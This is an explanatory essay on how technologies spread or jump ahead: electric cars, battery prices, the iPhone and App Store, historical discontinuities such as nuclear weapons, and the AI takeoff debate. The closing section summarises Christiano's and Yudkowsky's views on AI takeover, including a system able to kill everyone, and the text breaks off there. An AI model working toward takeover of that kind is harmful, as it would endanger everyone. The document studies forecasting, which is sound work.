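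Even then, most calls were voice only. Zoom counted about 10 million daily meeting participants in December 2019 and 300 million in April 2020. It counted a person who joined two meetings twice, but that can't explain a 30-fold increase. The pandemic had closed offices and schools, suddenly removing the alternative of meeting in person, and no new component had arrived. Weak demand was therefore an obstacle in ordinary times, but high prices are the better explanation for the 1970s, since they also kept the network small.

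### Electric cars before the First World War

Electric cars once had a large share of the American market. Taalbi and Nielsen (2021), in *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption*, describe petrol, electric and steam cars as equal contenders in 1900. A frequently quoted count of that year's output gives 1,681 steam cars, 1,575 electric and 936 petrol, which makes about 38 percent electric. Ten years later petrol cars dominated.

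Taalbi and Nielsen attribute the slow uptake of electric cars to the slow spread of electricity supply. They tested the usual explanation, that the cars were inferior and cost too much, on more than 36,000 American car models made between 1895 and 1942. In their summary for Scientific American, they report that electric cars were more expensive, but not relative to their performance. Early models were small and light, and by the 1910s electric cars averaged about 90 miles on a charge. In 1900 few American homes had electricity, so few owners could charge a car at home. Petrol needed no such network at first, because general stores could sell it in cans.

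*Infrastructure killed the electric car* (Bakker, 2021) implies that electric cars might have reached 68 to 79 percent of the market if the electricity grid had developed twenty years earlier. That figure depends on extending a statistical relationship to conditions that never occurred in America. It is also uncertain how drivers would have weighed hours of charging against a few minutes of filling a tank. An earlier grid would not have prevented improvements in petrol cars, such as the electric starter, which removed the hand crank from 1912, and Ford's assembly line, which cut prices from 1913. Still, the study makes it doubtful that electric cars lacked only a better battery.

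Even when electric cars have good batteries, access to charging stations still matters. *Technology Adoption and Early Network Infrastructure Provision* (2022) examines 422 Norwegian municipalities between 2010 and 2017, including some that had no charging stations at the start. Early stations increased sales of electric cars, and the evidence also fits "range anxiety", the fear of running out of charge far from a station.

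### Thirty years of cheaper batteries

A lithium-ion battery stores energy by moving lithium ions between two electrodes. Charging pushes the ions into one electrode, usually made of graphite, and they return to the other as the battery supplies current. Lithium is light, so the battery holds several times as much energy per kilogram as a lead-acid battery. Sony put the first commercial cells in video cameras, whose owners would pay a lot for a small, light battery.

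A car needs thousands of times as much capacity as a camera, which made the same cell far too dear. Ziegler and Trancik (2021), in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, combined many price series and estimated that the real price per unit of energy stored had fallen by about 97 percent since 1991. From 1992 to 2016 it fell by 13 percent a year. Each doubling of the total quantity sold went with a price reduction of about 20 percent:

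price after n doublings = first price × 0.8ⁿ

At that rate, a 97 percent fall takes nearly 16 doublings, or about a 50,000-fold increase in cumulative sales. Makers of cameras, laptops and phones bought most of the early cells, and their purchases funded much of the experience that later benefited carmakers. But the formula describes a correlation and does not prove that production itself lowered the price, because falling prices also increase sales.

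Ziegler and Trancik also counted improvements in how much energy a cell of a given size holds. This raised their estimate of the rate of improvement from 13 to 17 percent a year, because a buyer in 2016 got a battery that was smaller as well as cheaper for the same amount of energy.

Even after the cells went on sale in 1991, most of the reduction in their cost came from research and development, and no single discovery made them cheap. In an article published by MIT, Ziegler says research and development was the main source of the reduction for about twenty years, starting five years after the launch, and that the gains came from "many people" rather than a few individuals.

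The research firm BloombergNEF surveys the prices of whole battery packs every year. The last column below multiplies its average price by 60 kilowatt-hours, a typical battery size for a family car.

| Year | Price per kilowatt-hour | Pack of 60 kilowatt-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $1,474 | about $88,000 |
| 2025 | $108 | about $6,500 |
| 2026 | $117 | about $7,000 |

The first price comes from McKerracher, who heads the firm's transport research. The others come from BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) and Kothari's *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*. EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026) gives the 2025 figure as $111 instead of $108, so inflation accounts for part of the latest rise. BloombergNEF had expected another fall, but new tariffs and strong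 demand for grid storage batteries pushed the average up. The price of electric car packs rose by only 2 percent, to $104.

### Sales since 2020

Electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, made up 25 percent of new cars sold worldwide in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026). Sales exceeded 20 million, having grown by about 3.5 million in each of the previous five years. In July 2026, after a war in the Middle East had unsettled fuel prices, the agency raised its forecast for electric cars' share of 2026 sales by one percentage point to 29 percent, in *Quarterly sales of electric cars break records in several key markets* (2026). Only about 5 percent of the cars on the road were electric in 2025, because owners keep cars for many years.

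Electric cars took 97 percent of sales in Norway, almost 55 percent in China, 28 percent in Europe, just under 10 percent in the United States and less than 3 percent in Japan, although carmakers in all these places can buy lithium-ion cells. Norway exempted electric cars from its purchase tax. When the American government ended its tax credits in September 2025, electric car sales in the following quarter were 45 percent lower than a year earlier. Buyers were responding to the higher price rather than to any change in the battery, though some had also hurried to buy before the credit ended.

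### When the price is the obstacle

An absent part can hold up every user at once, so its arrival can take a device from useless to useful for all of them. A part that is too dear holds up each user until its price falls below what that user will pay. If people's limits differ widely, sales grow gradually even though the device has worked for years. The time between two prices follows from the yearly rate of decline:

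years = log(higher price ÷ lower price) ÷ −log(1 − yearly decline)

Suppose the price of batteries falls 13 percent a year. If the most eager buyer will pay $1,000 per kilowatt-hour and the most reluctant only $100, they will buy about 17 years apart. If all buyers' limits are between $100 and $110, they will all buy within about eight months. A steady fall in price can cause an abrupt rise in sales if buyers are willing to pay similar amounts. Network effects can also cause an abrupt rise, since each new subscriber to a video service makes it more useful to the next person.

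The distinction between a missing part and an expensive one is less clear in practice, because "too expensive" often means that nobody has found a cheaper way to make the part. In 1970 AT&T could build a video network, but it could not make the compression software and chips that would have made the network cheap. Likewise, nobody in 1991 could have made a $6,500 car battery at any scale of production. Getting there from Sony's cells took thousands of small discoveries.

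The difference matters most when predicting a change. A part that is too expensive usually already has some users, such as owners of video cameras in 1991, and a published price that outsiders can follow. But the date when it becomes cheap enough can still be hard to forecast. When Ziegler and Trancik extended the price series that earlier researchers had used, the projected dates for battery cells to fall below $75 per kilowatt-hour spanned nearly twenty years.

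## The iPhone and the App Store, 2007 to 2013

In January 2007 Apple, then known for computers and music players, announced a phone with a large touchscreen and almost no buttons. Other companies had been selling smartphones, which can run programs and go online, since 1994. The iPhone sold well within months, unlike the videophone and the early electric car. Smartphones rose from about a ninth of all phones sold in 2007 to more than half in 2013, and Apple's rivals sold most of them.

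### Smartphones before the iPhone

IBM's Simon, which went on sale in 1994, was a heavy mobile phone with a touchscreen, a calendar and email. Palm, a maker of pocket organisers, later sold phones that could run added programs. The BlackBerry, from the Canadian company Research In Motion, had a small keyboard and delivered email as it arrived. Nokia led the market with phones that ran Symbian, an operating system used by several manufacturers. At the end of 2006, Symbian users could already choose from 6,896 programs by outside companies, according to Comms Business' *The smartphone wars are hotting up*.

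The other ingredients were also already available. A Japanese carrier had opened a third-generation (3G) network, fast enough for web pages and video, in 2001. Many phones had web browsers, though most handled ordinary websites badly. The LG Prada, which had a finger-operated touchscreen, reached shops shortly before the iPhone. Invention & Technology's *Killer Apps* (2009) adds that Samsung had built a music player into a phone in 2000.

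### What Apple combined

Most earlier touchscreens had two thin layers that met when the user pressed them with a stylus, and they could register only one point at a time. The iPhone's capacitive screen could track several fingers at once. It had a grid of transparent conductors beneath the glass, and a finger, which also conducts electricity, slightly changed the charge stored at the nearest crossings. A chip measured the crossings many times a second and calculated the centre of each touch. Software then interpreted the touches as taps, scrolls or zooms. Engineers had understood capacitive sensing for decades, and in 2005 Apple had bought FingerWorks, a small company that made multi-touch keyboards and pads.

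The iPhone's parts made one another more useful. The 3.5-inch screen left no room for a plastic keyboard, so people typed on glass, which was tolerable only because the software predicted words and corrected mistakes. The large screen and finger zooming made it practical to read a full web page, shrunk to fit and then enlarged where the reader tapped. The browser, Safari, and the operating system were both adapted from those on Apple's computers. Apple (2007) quoted its chief executive, Steve Jobs, calling the iPhone "literally five years ahead of any other mobile phone".

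Apple also needed a carrier. American carriers usually decided what a phone could do and which software it ran, but Cingular, soon renamed AT&T, let Apple design the whole device. In return, Cingular became the only American carrier to offer the iPhone, under a multi-year agreement that Apple announced on the same day as the phone. The two companies also built Visual Voicemail, which let users pick messages from a list instead of hearing them in order. The service plans included unlimited data, so customers could browse without worrying about the bill.

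Writers usually credit the combination rather than any one part. Invention & Technology praises Apple for integrating very different hardware behind a simple interface. *Mapping the rise of the iPhone* reports the media scholar Gerard Goggin's less admiring view that Apple has a genius for collecting established technologies and selling them as a revolution. It also quotes another scholar's remark that Apple presented personalisation as its own invention. Both the praise and the criticism make the iPhone a poor example of a technology completed by one missing component, because "integration" means getting all the parts right together, and nobody in 2006 could have listed that as the one component to add to a Nokia phone.

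### Was web browsing the reason?

*Browsing as the killer app* (West and Mace, 2010) gives a more specific explanation. Since the mid-1990s, phone companies had expected people to want a separate "mobile internet" with its own services and chain of suppliers. West and Mace argue that Apple succeeded because it treated the phone as another way to reach the internet people already used, and because it already knew how to build complete computer systems. On this account, a browser that handled ordinary pages was valuable from the first day because millions of websites already existed, whereas a company that invented a new mobile service had to persuade publishers to create content for it.

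The industry's investments support this account. British carriers paid £22.5 billion for 3G licences in 2000, expecting faster networks to bring people online. The first iPhone had no 3G, only Wi-Fi and EDGE, an older and much slower network, but it still got people to browse the web. By April 2010 iPhones accounted for more than a third of American mobile internet traffic.

Early sales also fit West and Mace's argument. PalmInfocenter's *Smartphones Showed Strong Growth in 2007*, which reprints figures from the research firm Canalys, puts Apple's share of the American smartphone market at 28 percent in the last quarter of 2007. The iPhone still had no outside programs then, so they cannot explain its early success. But the phone was also a music player with an unusual touchscreen, made by Apple, and West and Mace's argument can't show how many people would have bought it for those reasons.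 The two also had ties to the industry. Pacific Standard's *Why the iPhone Won* notes that Mace had worked for both Apple and Palm, and that West had run a company that made Macintosh software.

### The second launch, July 2008

The first iPhone cost $499 or $599, even with a two-year contract. By the following summer the price was $399. The phone was on sale in only a handful of countries, and Apple did not allow outside companies to install programs on it. In June 2007 Jobs had told developers to write web pages that behaved like programs instead, but that October he decided to allow outside programs.

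In July 2008 Apple released the iPhone 3G, which could use the faster networks, and opened the App Store, where users could buy apps directly from the phone. The new phone cost $199 with a contract, because the carrier now paid Apple a subsidy and recovered it from customers each month. In America the cheapest plan rose from about $60 to $70 a month. Customers therefore paid $200 less upfront, which was the price they saw, but $240 more for service over two years.

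The App Store also reached existing iPhones through a software update. Apple took 30 percent of each sale, handled payment through the accounts customers already used to buy music, and checked each program before listing it. The number of outside programs for Symbian had grown to 8,736 by the end of 2007, according to Digital Lifestyles' *Symbian Shift 77.3m Units In 2007*, but owners often had to find them on scattered websites and copy them from a computer. Bresnahan, Davis and Yin, in *Economic Value Creation in Mobile Applications*, attribute much of the rapid growth in apps to Apple and Google lowering the cost of developing and distributing them.

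Users downloaded 500 million apps within about six months of the App Store's opening. Jobs said in August 2008 that sales had averaged about $1 million a day in the store's first month. Apple said customers spent more than $10 billion in the store in 2013, or about $27 million a day.

The App Store fits the missing-piece claim better than the original iPhone does. In 2007 Apple introduced a new screen, interface, browser and carrier agreement together, so no single addition stands out. When the App Store opened in 2008, the phones, programmers and paying customers already existed, and the store connected them almost at once. The iPhone was already useful without the store, since millions of people had bought one. The store completed the market for phone software, which had been small and awkward.

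Few people named the App Store in advance as the missing part. Cloud Four's *iPhone App Store*, written by mobile developers about half a year after the store opened, says that its success looked obvious by then but had not in early 2008. Apple's initial refusal to allow outside programs is stronger evidence, because Apple had something to lose by refusing and decided before anyone knew the outcome. By contrast, AT&T's chief engineer had asked for a telephone repeater years before he got one.

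The store's effect on iPhone sales is hard to isolate because the cheaper, faster phone came out the same week and went on sale in many more countries. App downloads and spending are better measures of what the store added.

### Did smartphone sales break from their trend?

The table shows worldwide sales in millions, based on counts by the research firm Gartner.

| Year | iPhones | All smartphones | Growth in smartphones | Smartphones as share of all phones |
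|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 3 | 122 | see below | 11% |
| 2008 | 11 | 139 | 14% | 11% |
| 2009 | 25 | 172 | 24% | 14% |
| 2010 | 47 | 297 | 72% | 19% |
| 2011 | 90 | 472 | 58% | 26% |
| 2012 | 130 | 680 | 44% | 39% |
| 2013 | 151 | 968 | 42% | 54% |

Gartner (2014) gives the unit sales for the last two years, and AppleInsider's *Apple surpasses Sony, Motorola in total handset sales* gives Gartner's iPhone counts for 2009 and 2010. The other iPhone figures are calculated from market shares and growth rates. For example, Apple had 8.2 percent of the 2008 market, according to E-Commerce Times, and its sales grew 245 percent that year, according to Elmer-DeWitt's *iPhone sales grew 245% in 2008* (2009). Gartner put the smartphone's share for 2011 at 31 percent, but 472 million out of 1.8 billion phones is 26 percent, so the higher figure is probably for the last quarter.

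Smartphone shipments were already growing fast before the iPhone. Canalys' *64 million smart phones shipped worldwide in 2006* (2007) reported a 63 percent rise, from 39.4 million in 2005 to 64.1 million in 2006. By Canalys' count, combined shipments of smartphones and wireless handhelds, which included many BlackBerrys, rose 60 percent in both 2006 and 2007, so the iPhone's first half-year on sale had no visible effect on the world total. Growth fell sharply in 2008, which Gartner attributed to a shortage of compelling new phones and a weak economy that made data plans unaffordable for most consumers.

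Firms define smartphones differently, so estimates of the earlier growth rate vary. The research firm IDC counted 56 million in 2005 and 80.5 million in 2006, an increase of only 44 percent, according to Fierce Network's *Smartphone market gaining steam*. If sales had grown at that rate from Gartner's figure of 122 million in 2007, they would have reached about 1,080 million in 2013. At 60 percent, they would have reached 2,050 million, more than all the phones sold that year. Actual sales were 968 million, below both projections.

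Smartphone sales grew fastest in 2010, three years after the iPhone's launch, but that growth looks like a jump only when measured against the slow years just before it. Sales grew by about 19 percent a year from 2007 to 2009, a trend that predicts 205 million for 2010. Actual sales of 297 million were about 2.2 years ahead of that trend, far short of the ten years that AI Impacts counts as substantial. Phones running Google's Android contributed more to the rise than the iPhone did. Their sales grew nearly tenfold that year, according to Knowledgespeak, while the iPhone accounted for about 22 million of the 124 million additional smartphones sold.

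At first, Apple took much of its market share from rivals. In 2008 iPhone sales rose by about 8 million while Nokia's smartphone sales were flat, and by the end of that year Symbian's share had fallen from 62 percent to 47 percent. From 2007 to 2013 total smartphone sales grew eightfold, and Apple accounted for only about a sixth of the increase. By 2013 Android had 78 percent of the market and Apple 16 percent.

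In North America, by contrast, smartphone shipments doubled in 2007, from 10.3 million to 20.9 million. Even if Apple had sold all 3 million of its 2007 iPhones there, they would account for less than a third of the increase. BlackBerry sales were also growing quickly. North American shipments rose another 69 percent in 2008, according to Gartner, while the world market grew by only 14 percent. The iPhone probably accelerated American adoption, but it was not the only cause.

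World totals could still understate Apple's influence, because other companies copied its design. Canalys observed in early 2008 that the iPhone's interface had prompted a wave of design work among competitors. By the end of that year, buyers could choose touchscreen phones from Samsung, Research In Motion and T-Mobile, whose G1 was the first to run Android. Jobs had claimed a five-year lead less than two years earlier, though phones with similar screens were not necessarily as good as the iPhone. Without these imitations, growth might have slowed much more as the market got larger, but sales figures can't show whether it would have, because nobody can observe the market without the iPhone.

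The smartphone category also obscures a change in what people bought. In 2006 a smartphone was often a Nokia used mainly for calls, while many buyers in 2013 used theirs to browse the web, navigate and run apps. Phones could have improved abruptly even though the number of devices grew smoothly, but there is no long record of phone quality to show how many years of earlier progress a jump would equal.

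### Why uptake was so fast

The Pew Research Center found that 35 percent of American adults owned a smartphone in May 2011 and 56 percent in May 2013, less than six years after the first iPhone went on sale. Electric light took more than four decades to reach half of American homes, and radio reached about 40 percent of households 24 years after the triode's invention. Smartphone adoption looks slower when counted from IBM's Simon instead of the iPhone, because smartphones took 19 years from then to outsell ordinary phones.

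The ordinary mobile phone is a closer comparison. Manufacturers sold 100 million in 1997 and passed a billion in 2006, according to Comms Business' *1 billion units shipped*, a tenfold increase in nine years. Smartphone sales grew only slightly faster, increasing nearly eightfold in the six years after 2007.

Smartphone makers could use much of what earlier industry had already built. Carriers had networks, shops and monthly billing. Apple hired Foxconn, an established contract manufacturer, to make its first phone instead of building a factory. Google supplied the maps, and Yahoo offered iPhone owners free email. Most importantly, people were already buying phones, 1.15 billion of them in 2007 according to Gartner figures reported by techpartner.news, and replacing them every few years. A smartphone could replace a phone they were going to buy anyway. By contrast, Edison's customers had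 to have their buildings wired first, and car owners wait much longer between purchases.

Carriers could also slow the spread. Apple's exclusive agreements limited who could buy an iPhone, and MacTech's *Apple sees 87.2% growth in worldwide mobile device sales* (2011) attributes most of the iPhone's growth in 2010 to new countries and the end of those agreements, which made it available through 185 carriers. Competition between carriers lowered the cost of data plans. In poorer countries the price of the phone mattered more. Six years after wealthy Americans could first buy an iPhone, India's smartphone sales grew 167 percent in the last quarter of 2013, the fastest growth of any country Gartner tracked. Gartner expected cheaper models to drive later sales.

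## Counting sudden jumps in the history of technology, 2015 to 2020

The rise in smartphone sales was not a substantial jump by AI Impacts' standard. Famous inventions are a poor guide to how often larger jumps happen, because people remember inventions for many reasons besides abruptness. Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts collected data on 38 technological trends and found ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead of schedule. At most two of the ten resemble a device completed by its last part.

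### Ninety suggestions and 38 trends

The researchers started with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. According to AI Impacts, they asked for examples on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched online images for graphs with sudden rises. They left about fifty suggestions unexamined or unfinished and completed 21 case studies, some of which covered several trends. In the study of buildings, for example, they tracked both the tallest structure ever built and the tallest still standing.

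For each new record, the researchers reassessed the earlier trend, which could be a straight line or steady percentage growth. After one unexpectedly high record, they kept the old rate, but after two in a row they generally started a new, faster trend. They did not assess records with fewer than two predecessors, because there was no trend to compare them with.

This procedure produced 88 jumps worth more than ten years of progress, 39 of them worth more than a hundred. A researcher judged only 20 of the 88 to be robust, meaning clear departures from an established trend, and 14 of those were worth more than a hundred years. The 14 came from ten events, because some events raised several measures at once. Katja Grace, one of the researchers, wrote in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) that corrections to the data might change the list by one or two entries, but that she would be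 surprised if they added or removed more than three.

| Event | Date | Measure | Gain on previous record | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, Egypt | about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | 4.8 times | 8,500 |
| Telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 32 times | 2,085 |
| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | Ship size | 5 to 6 times | 400 |
| Telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 78 times | 1,335 |
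| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude | 2.5 times | 227 |
| Non-stop Atlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 4 times | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | 1.9 times | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | 2,400 times | 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 35 times | 500 |
| Superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 2.7 times | 140 |

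Some of these results depend heavily on the assumed shape of the trend. AI Impacts compared the Great Eastern, a giant British steamship, with the largest Royal Navy warships because it lacked a full series for other vessels. If warship size is assumed to grow by a steady percentage each year, the ship was about 400 years ahead of the trend. But the percentage growth rate had itself been rising, along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early. Using the curve also removes all 19 jumps in warship size, more than a fifth of the 88.

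### Nuclear weapons

Engineers compare explosives by the weight of TNT that would do the same job. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* starts with gunpowder, which was about half as powerful as TNT for its weight around the year 800. The strongest chemical explosive in the data, from 1942, was 1.85 times as powerful. Explosives had therefore improved by about 0.115 percent a year for more than eleven centuries. Fat Man, the bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki in August 1945, was about 4,500 times as powerful as its weight in TNT. At the earlier rate, and using natural logarithms, that gain would have taken:

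ln(4,500 ÷ 1.85) ÷ 0.00115 ≈ 6,800 years

AI Impacts rounds the jump to 7,000 years. The jump is still more than 3,000 years when assuming a straight line or leaving out gunpowder. The comparison slightly understates the gain, because Fat Man's weight includes the casing and machinery, while the other weights are for the explosive alone.

A chemical explosive releases energy by rearranging the bonds between atoms, while a nuclear weapon splits the nuclei of atoms, which hold far more energy. AI Impacts attributes the jump from one to the other to this gap in energy. Adding a part to a TNT bomb could not have closed the gap. People often attribute the jump to the chain reaction, which cannot sustain itself below a certain mass of material.

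The atomic bomb also needed more than one missing component. About 90 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost went to building factories and producing uranium and plutonium. Grace puts the total at about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. According to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, even physicists generally thought such weapons impossible a few years before their use, so nobody had considered the investment and turned it down. AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?* concludes that by the time scientists discovered a bomb was possible, it was already worth building. The United States therefore started almost as soon as it knew a bomb was feasible, and spent heavily from the beginning.

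The first nuclear bombs cost more than TNT for the same explosive power. Building one more bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, in 2014 dollars, and the average cost, including development, was about $111,000. TNT had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The comparison is biased towards TNT because its price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, but it gives no sign of a jump in value for money. Paul Christiano's *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a post on an online forum, estimates that the bombs were roughly competitive with firebombing during the war and about ten times cheaper by 1950, when the United States had more than a hundred. He concluded that the weapons took about four years to build and another four to overtake conventional explosives by a wide margin.

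Readers of the post disagreed about how much this delay mattered. One pointed out that in 1948 the United States had barely a dozen bombs, most of them unusable for lack of maintenance, and only slow bombers to carry them. Another objected that cost per ton does not capture the main change, since a single aircraft could now destroy a city, which had previously taken a whole bombing campaign. This reader suggested measuring the time needed to destroy each target instead. By that measure, military value rose sharply in 1945, though a dozen bombs could not have sustained the advantage for long.

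### Penicillin and the cotton gin

Penicillin is one of the most celebrated discoveries in medicine, and treating syphilis was among its main early uses. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' progress in reducing American deaths from syphilis between 1916 and 2015, or in reducing reported cases between 1941 and 2008. Deaths fell steeply in the 1940s, but the fastest drop came slightly before doctors could have been using penicillin widely.

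Doctors already had a syphilis drug so effective that people called it the "magic bullet". Penicillin seems to have cured few patients whom the older drug, properly used, would not have. But it was much less unpleasant to take, so more patients probably completed their treatment. AI Impacts therefore also looked at the total burden of treatment, including side effects, but found no figures for it. The researchers' rough impression was that the burden had already been falling fast, since doctors were still using mercury not long before the magic bullet. Penicillin may also have caused a jump in the treatment of pneumonia or infected wounds, but AI Impacts did not examine those uses.

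Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in cotton cleaned per worker per day, but AI Impacts does not call the jump robust because the early data are too poor. Two obscure gins, from 1747 and 1788, appear to have been more than a thousand years ahead, probably because earlier records are missing. American cotton production was growing just as fast before Whitney's gin as after it, and people kept using other methods for at least sixty years.

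### Books, flight and telecommunications

The printing press is not among the ten events, because AI Impacts did not consider the jump in book output after it robust. The results for flight depend on the measure. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* covers 1903 to 1976 and includes only one jump of more than ten years, when the Fairey Delta 2, a British research jet, set a record in 1956 that was 19 years ahead of the trend. This series begins with the Wright brothers, so they could not have caused a jump in it. Aeroplanes caused a large jump in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, but only in 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew from Newfoundland to Ireland in a modified bomber.

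AI Impacts measured progress in telecommunications by multiplying the information a system could carry each second by the distance it could carry it. From 1840 to 2015 this figure never jumped by as much as ten years' worth of progress, even when the triode amplifier arrived. The transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866 caused enormous jumps only in the speed of short messages. The 1858 cable took 16 hours to send 98 words. A ship crossed the Atlantic in about nine days, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by sea.

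### What caused the ten jumps

AI Impacts did not classify the jumps by whether one missing component had completed the technology. Judging by Grace's account of each, the two transatlantic telegraph cables come closest to fitting that description. Europe and North America already had telegraph lines on land, and a cable under the ocean connected them. But the 1858 cable failed after about a month, and Cyrus Field, the businessman behind both cables, took eight years to replace it. The project lacked funding for much of the delay, and Field spent most of those years raising money.

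Nuclear weapons and the 1987 superconductor depended on new physics or new materials. Physicists had thought their theory ruled out superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance, at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. Then researchers tried ceramics instead of metal alloys, and within two years the record temperature rose to more than 90 degrees above absolute zero.

Three of the other jumps were in size: the pyramid, the Great Eastern and the George Washington Bridge. Demand for a crossing between New York and New Jersey was exceptional, and the bridge's designer used a new theory that allowed a much thinner deck. The Great Eastern was the project of one ambitious engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel. It never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun also broke a record that few people were trying to break. Germany used it to frighten Parisians from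 75 miles away, and Grace suggests that such a gun had been possible for some time but not worth building.

Aeroplanes and intercontinental missiles were already improving gradually, but they could not compete for the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until they had the range to make the trip. For a non-stop flight, aeroplanes needed a range of about 1,600 miles. Grace notes that the Wrights' 1903 machine could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liners in 1909. Had it been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. By the time aeroplanes could make the crossing, they were four times as fast as the liners.

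A missile flies unpowered for most of its journey, so it must reach about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The aircraft record for the crossing was 288 knots, which meant the first missile to cross had to cause a jump. Anyone following the speed of rockets could have predicted it, because rockets had been visibly improving for years, unlike a device that does nothing until its last part is added.

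Jumps were most common in measures of a single feature, such as a ship's size. The 16 trends of this kind, all for usable products, averaged 4.6 jumps each, including jumps that were not robust, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. The three trends that roughly measured value for money had no jumps, although poor data may have hidden some. AI Impacts found that the speed of ocean liners rose in small steps while companies competed for a prestigious speed title. This weakly supports the idea that jumps are more common where people are not trying hard.

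### How common are large jumps?

Twelve of the 38 trends (32 percent) had at least one large, robust jump. The researchers looked for cases that seemed abrupt, so they regard this share as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. These jumps accounted for an average of 14 percent of the progress in each trend. Growth also tended to be faster after a jump. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change came with a jump, although Grace called this a quick observation that needed checking. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 superconductor and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards.

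People who expect gradual progress in AI later cited the study, but its sample cannot show how often ordinary technologies advance abruptly. In *Added techprior database*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2020) tried to estimate that rate from 50 technologies in a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had advanced abruptly at some point, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. He rated 12 of the jumps as big, including those in aviation, printing, radio and nuclear weapons. He credited the jump in aviation to the Wright brothers, whom he considered more analytical and capable than their predecessors.

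Sempere then assumed that a third of the big jumps would pass AI Impacts' test for large and robust ones, which gives 4 of the 50 technologies, or 8 percent. AI Impacts had studied seven of his 12 big cases and found large, robust jumps in three, so the assumption is reasonable, though it rests on few cases. He acknowledged that his own interest in jumps may have led him to see too many. He also thought AI Impacts' test was too strict, because it excluded printing. For AI he raised the estimate to about 30 percent, without a formal method.

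### From invention to widespread use

These counts mostly concern performance, and adoption can follow a different course. According to AI Impacts' *Incomplete case studies of discontinuous progress*, which is based on only a casual look at the evidence, sewing machines seem to have improved slowly before the public took them up, probably once they became cheap enough.

In 2010 the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn published estimates of when 166 countries adopted 15 technologies, including railways, electricity, telephones, cars and computers. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies arrived sooner. The average includes many poor countries that adopted late, so it overstates the delay where inventors worked. But the average measures the delay until a technology's arrival in a country, which can be decades before most people there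 use it.

Marketing researchers have measured a shorter delay, from a product's first sale to the year its sales begin to climb steeply. In 1997 Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis reported on 31 household durables sold in the United States. On average, sales of those launched after the Second World War began to climb steeply about six years after launch, when the price had fallen to 63 percent of its original level and 1.7 percent of households owned one.

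In 2002 Rajshree Agarwal and Barry Bayus studied 30 consumer and industrial products and found that the entry of new firms explained the timing better than falling prices did. They argued that the first versions of a product are usually crude, and that new firms improve it and make it better known. The two explanations are hard to separate because new competitors also push prices down. Both samples include only products that eventually sold well, so neither can show how often products fail, as the Picturephone did.

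## Historical comparisons in the debate on how fast AI would advance, 2018 to 2022

Counts of past jumps help to forecast AI only if AI will develop as other technologies have. In 2021 two researchers argued for several weeks about whether it will. Paul Christiano, who works on AI safety, expected weaker AI systems to change the world a great deal before the most powerful ones existed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expected the economy to change little until one system suddenly became powerful enough to kill everyone. Both discussed the aeroplane and the atomic bomb but drew opposite conclusions from them.

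### Christiano's test of a slow takeoff

Yudkowsky had a similar argument in 2008 with the economist Robin Hanson, who thought AI would develop over decades through many separate inventions, as industry had. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), a blogger's summary of the later debate, describes how Christiano took over the gradualist side with a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano proposed a test for a slow takeoff: world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. The growth rate that each doubling requires is:

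yearly growth = 2^(1 ÷ years to double) − 1

World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing 2.8 percent a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 percent a year, and doubling in one requires 100 percent. Even Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore bring faster growth than the world economy has ever seen. He called it slow because weaker systems would speed up the economy before the most powerful ones arrived. A later post, *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, says the word led people to confuse smooth progress with late progress, and suggests "soft" and "hard" instead.

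AI Impacts looked for exceptions to Christiano's rule by checking whether world output had ever doubled without an earlier doubling that took four times as long. It found one possible exception around the beginning of agriculture, in about 9000 BC, but records from that time are sparse. Output also doubled in the three centuries after 1300, after falling between 1100 and 1300, but this was not an exception because a slower doubling had come before it.

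He mainly argued that people can usually build a slightly worse version of a valuable machine before they can build the good one. If a developer could raise the money to train an AI able to take over the world, he wrote, someone could have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that merely transformed it, and made enormous profits in the meantime. He thought that a single decisive insight, or "secret sauce", had rarely had such an effect in the past, and that AI applications so far had depended relatively little on key insights. He asked people who disagreed to name the historical examples they found most convincing. According to Alexander, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

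### Yudkowsky's examples

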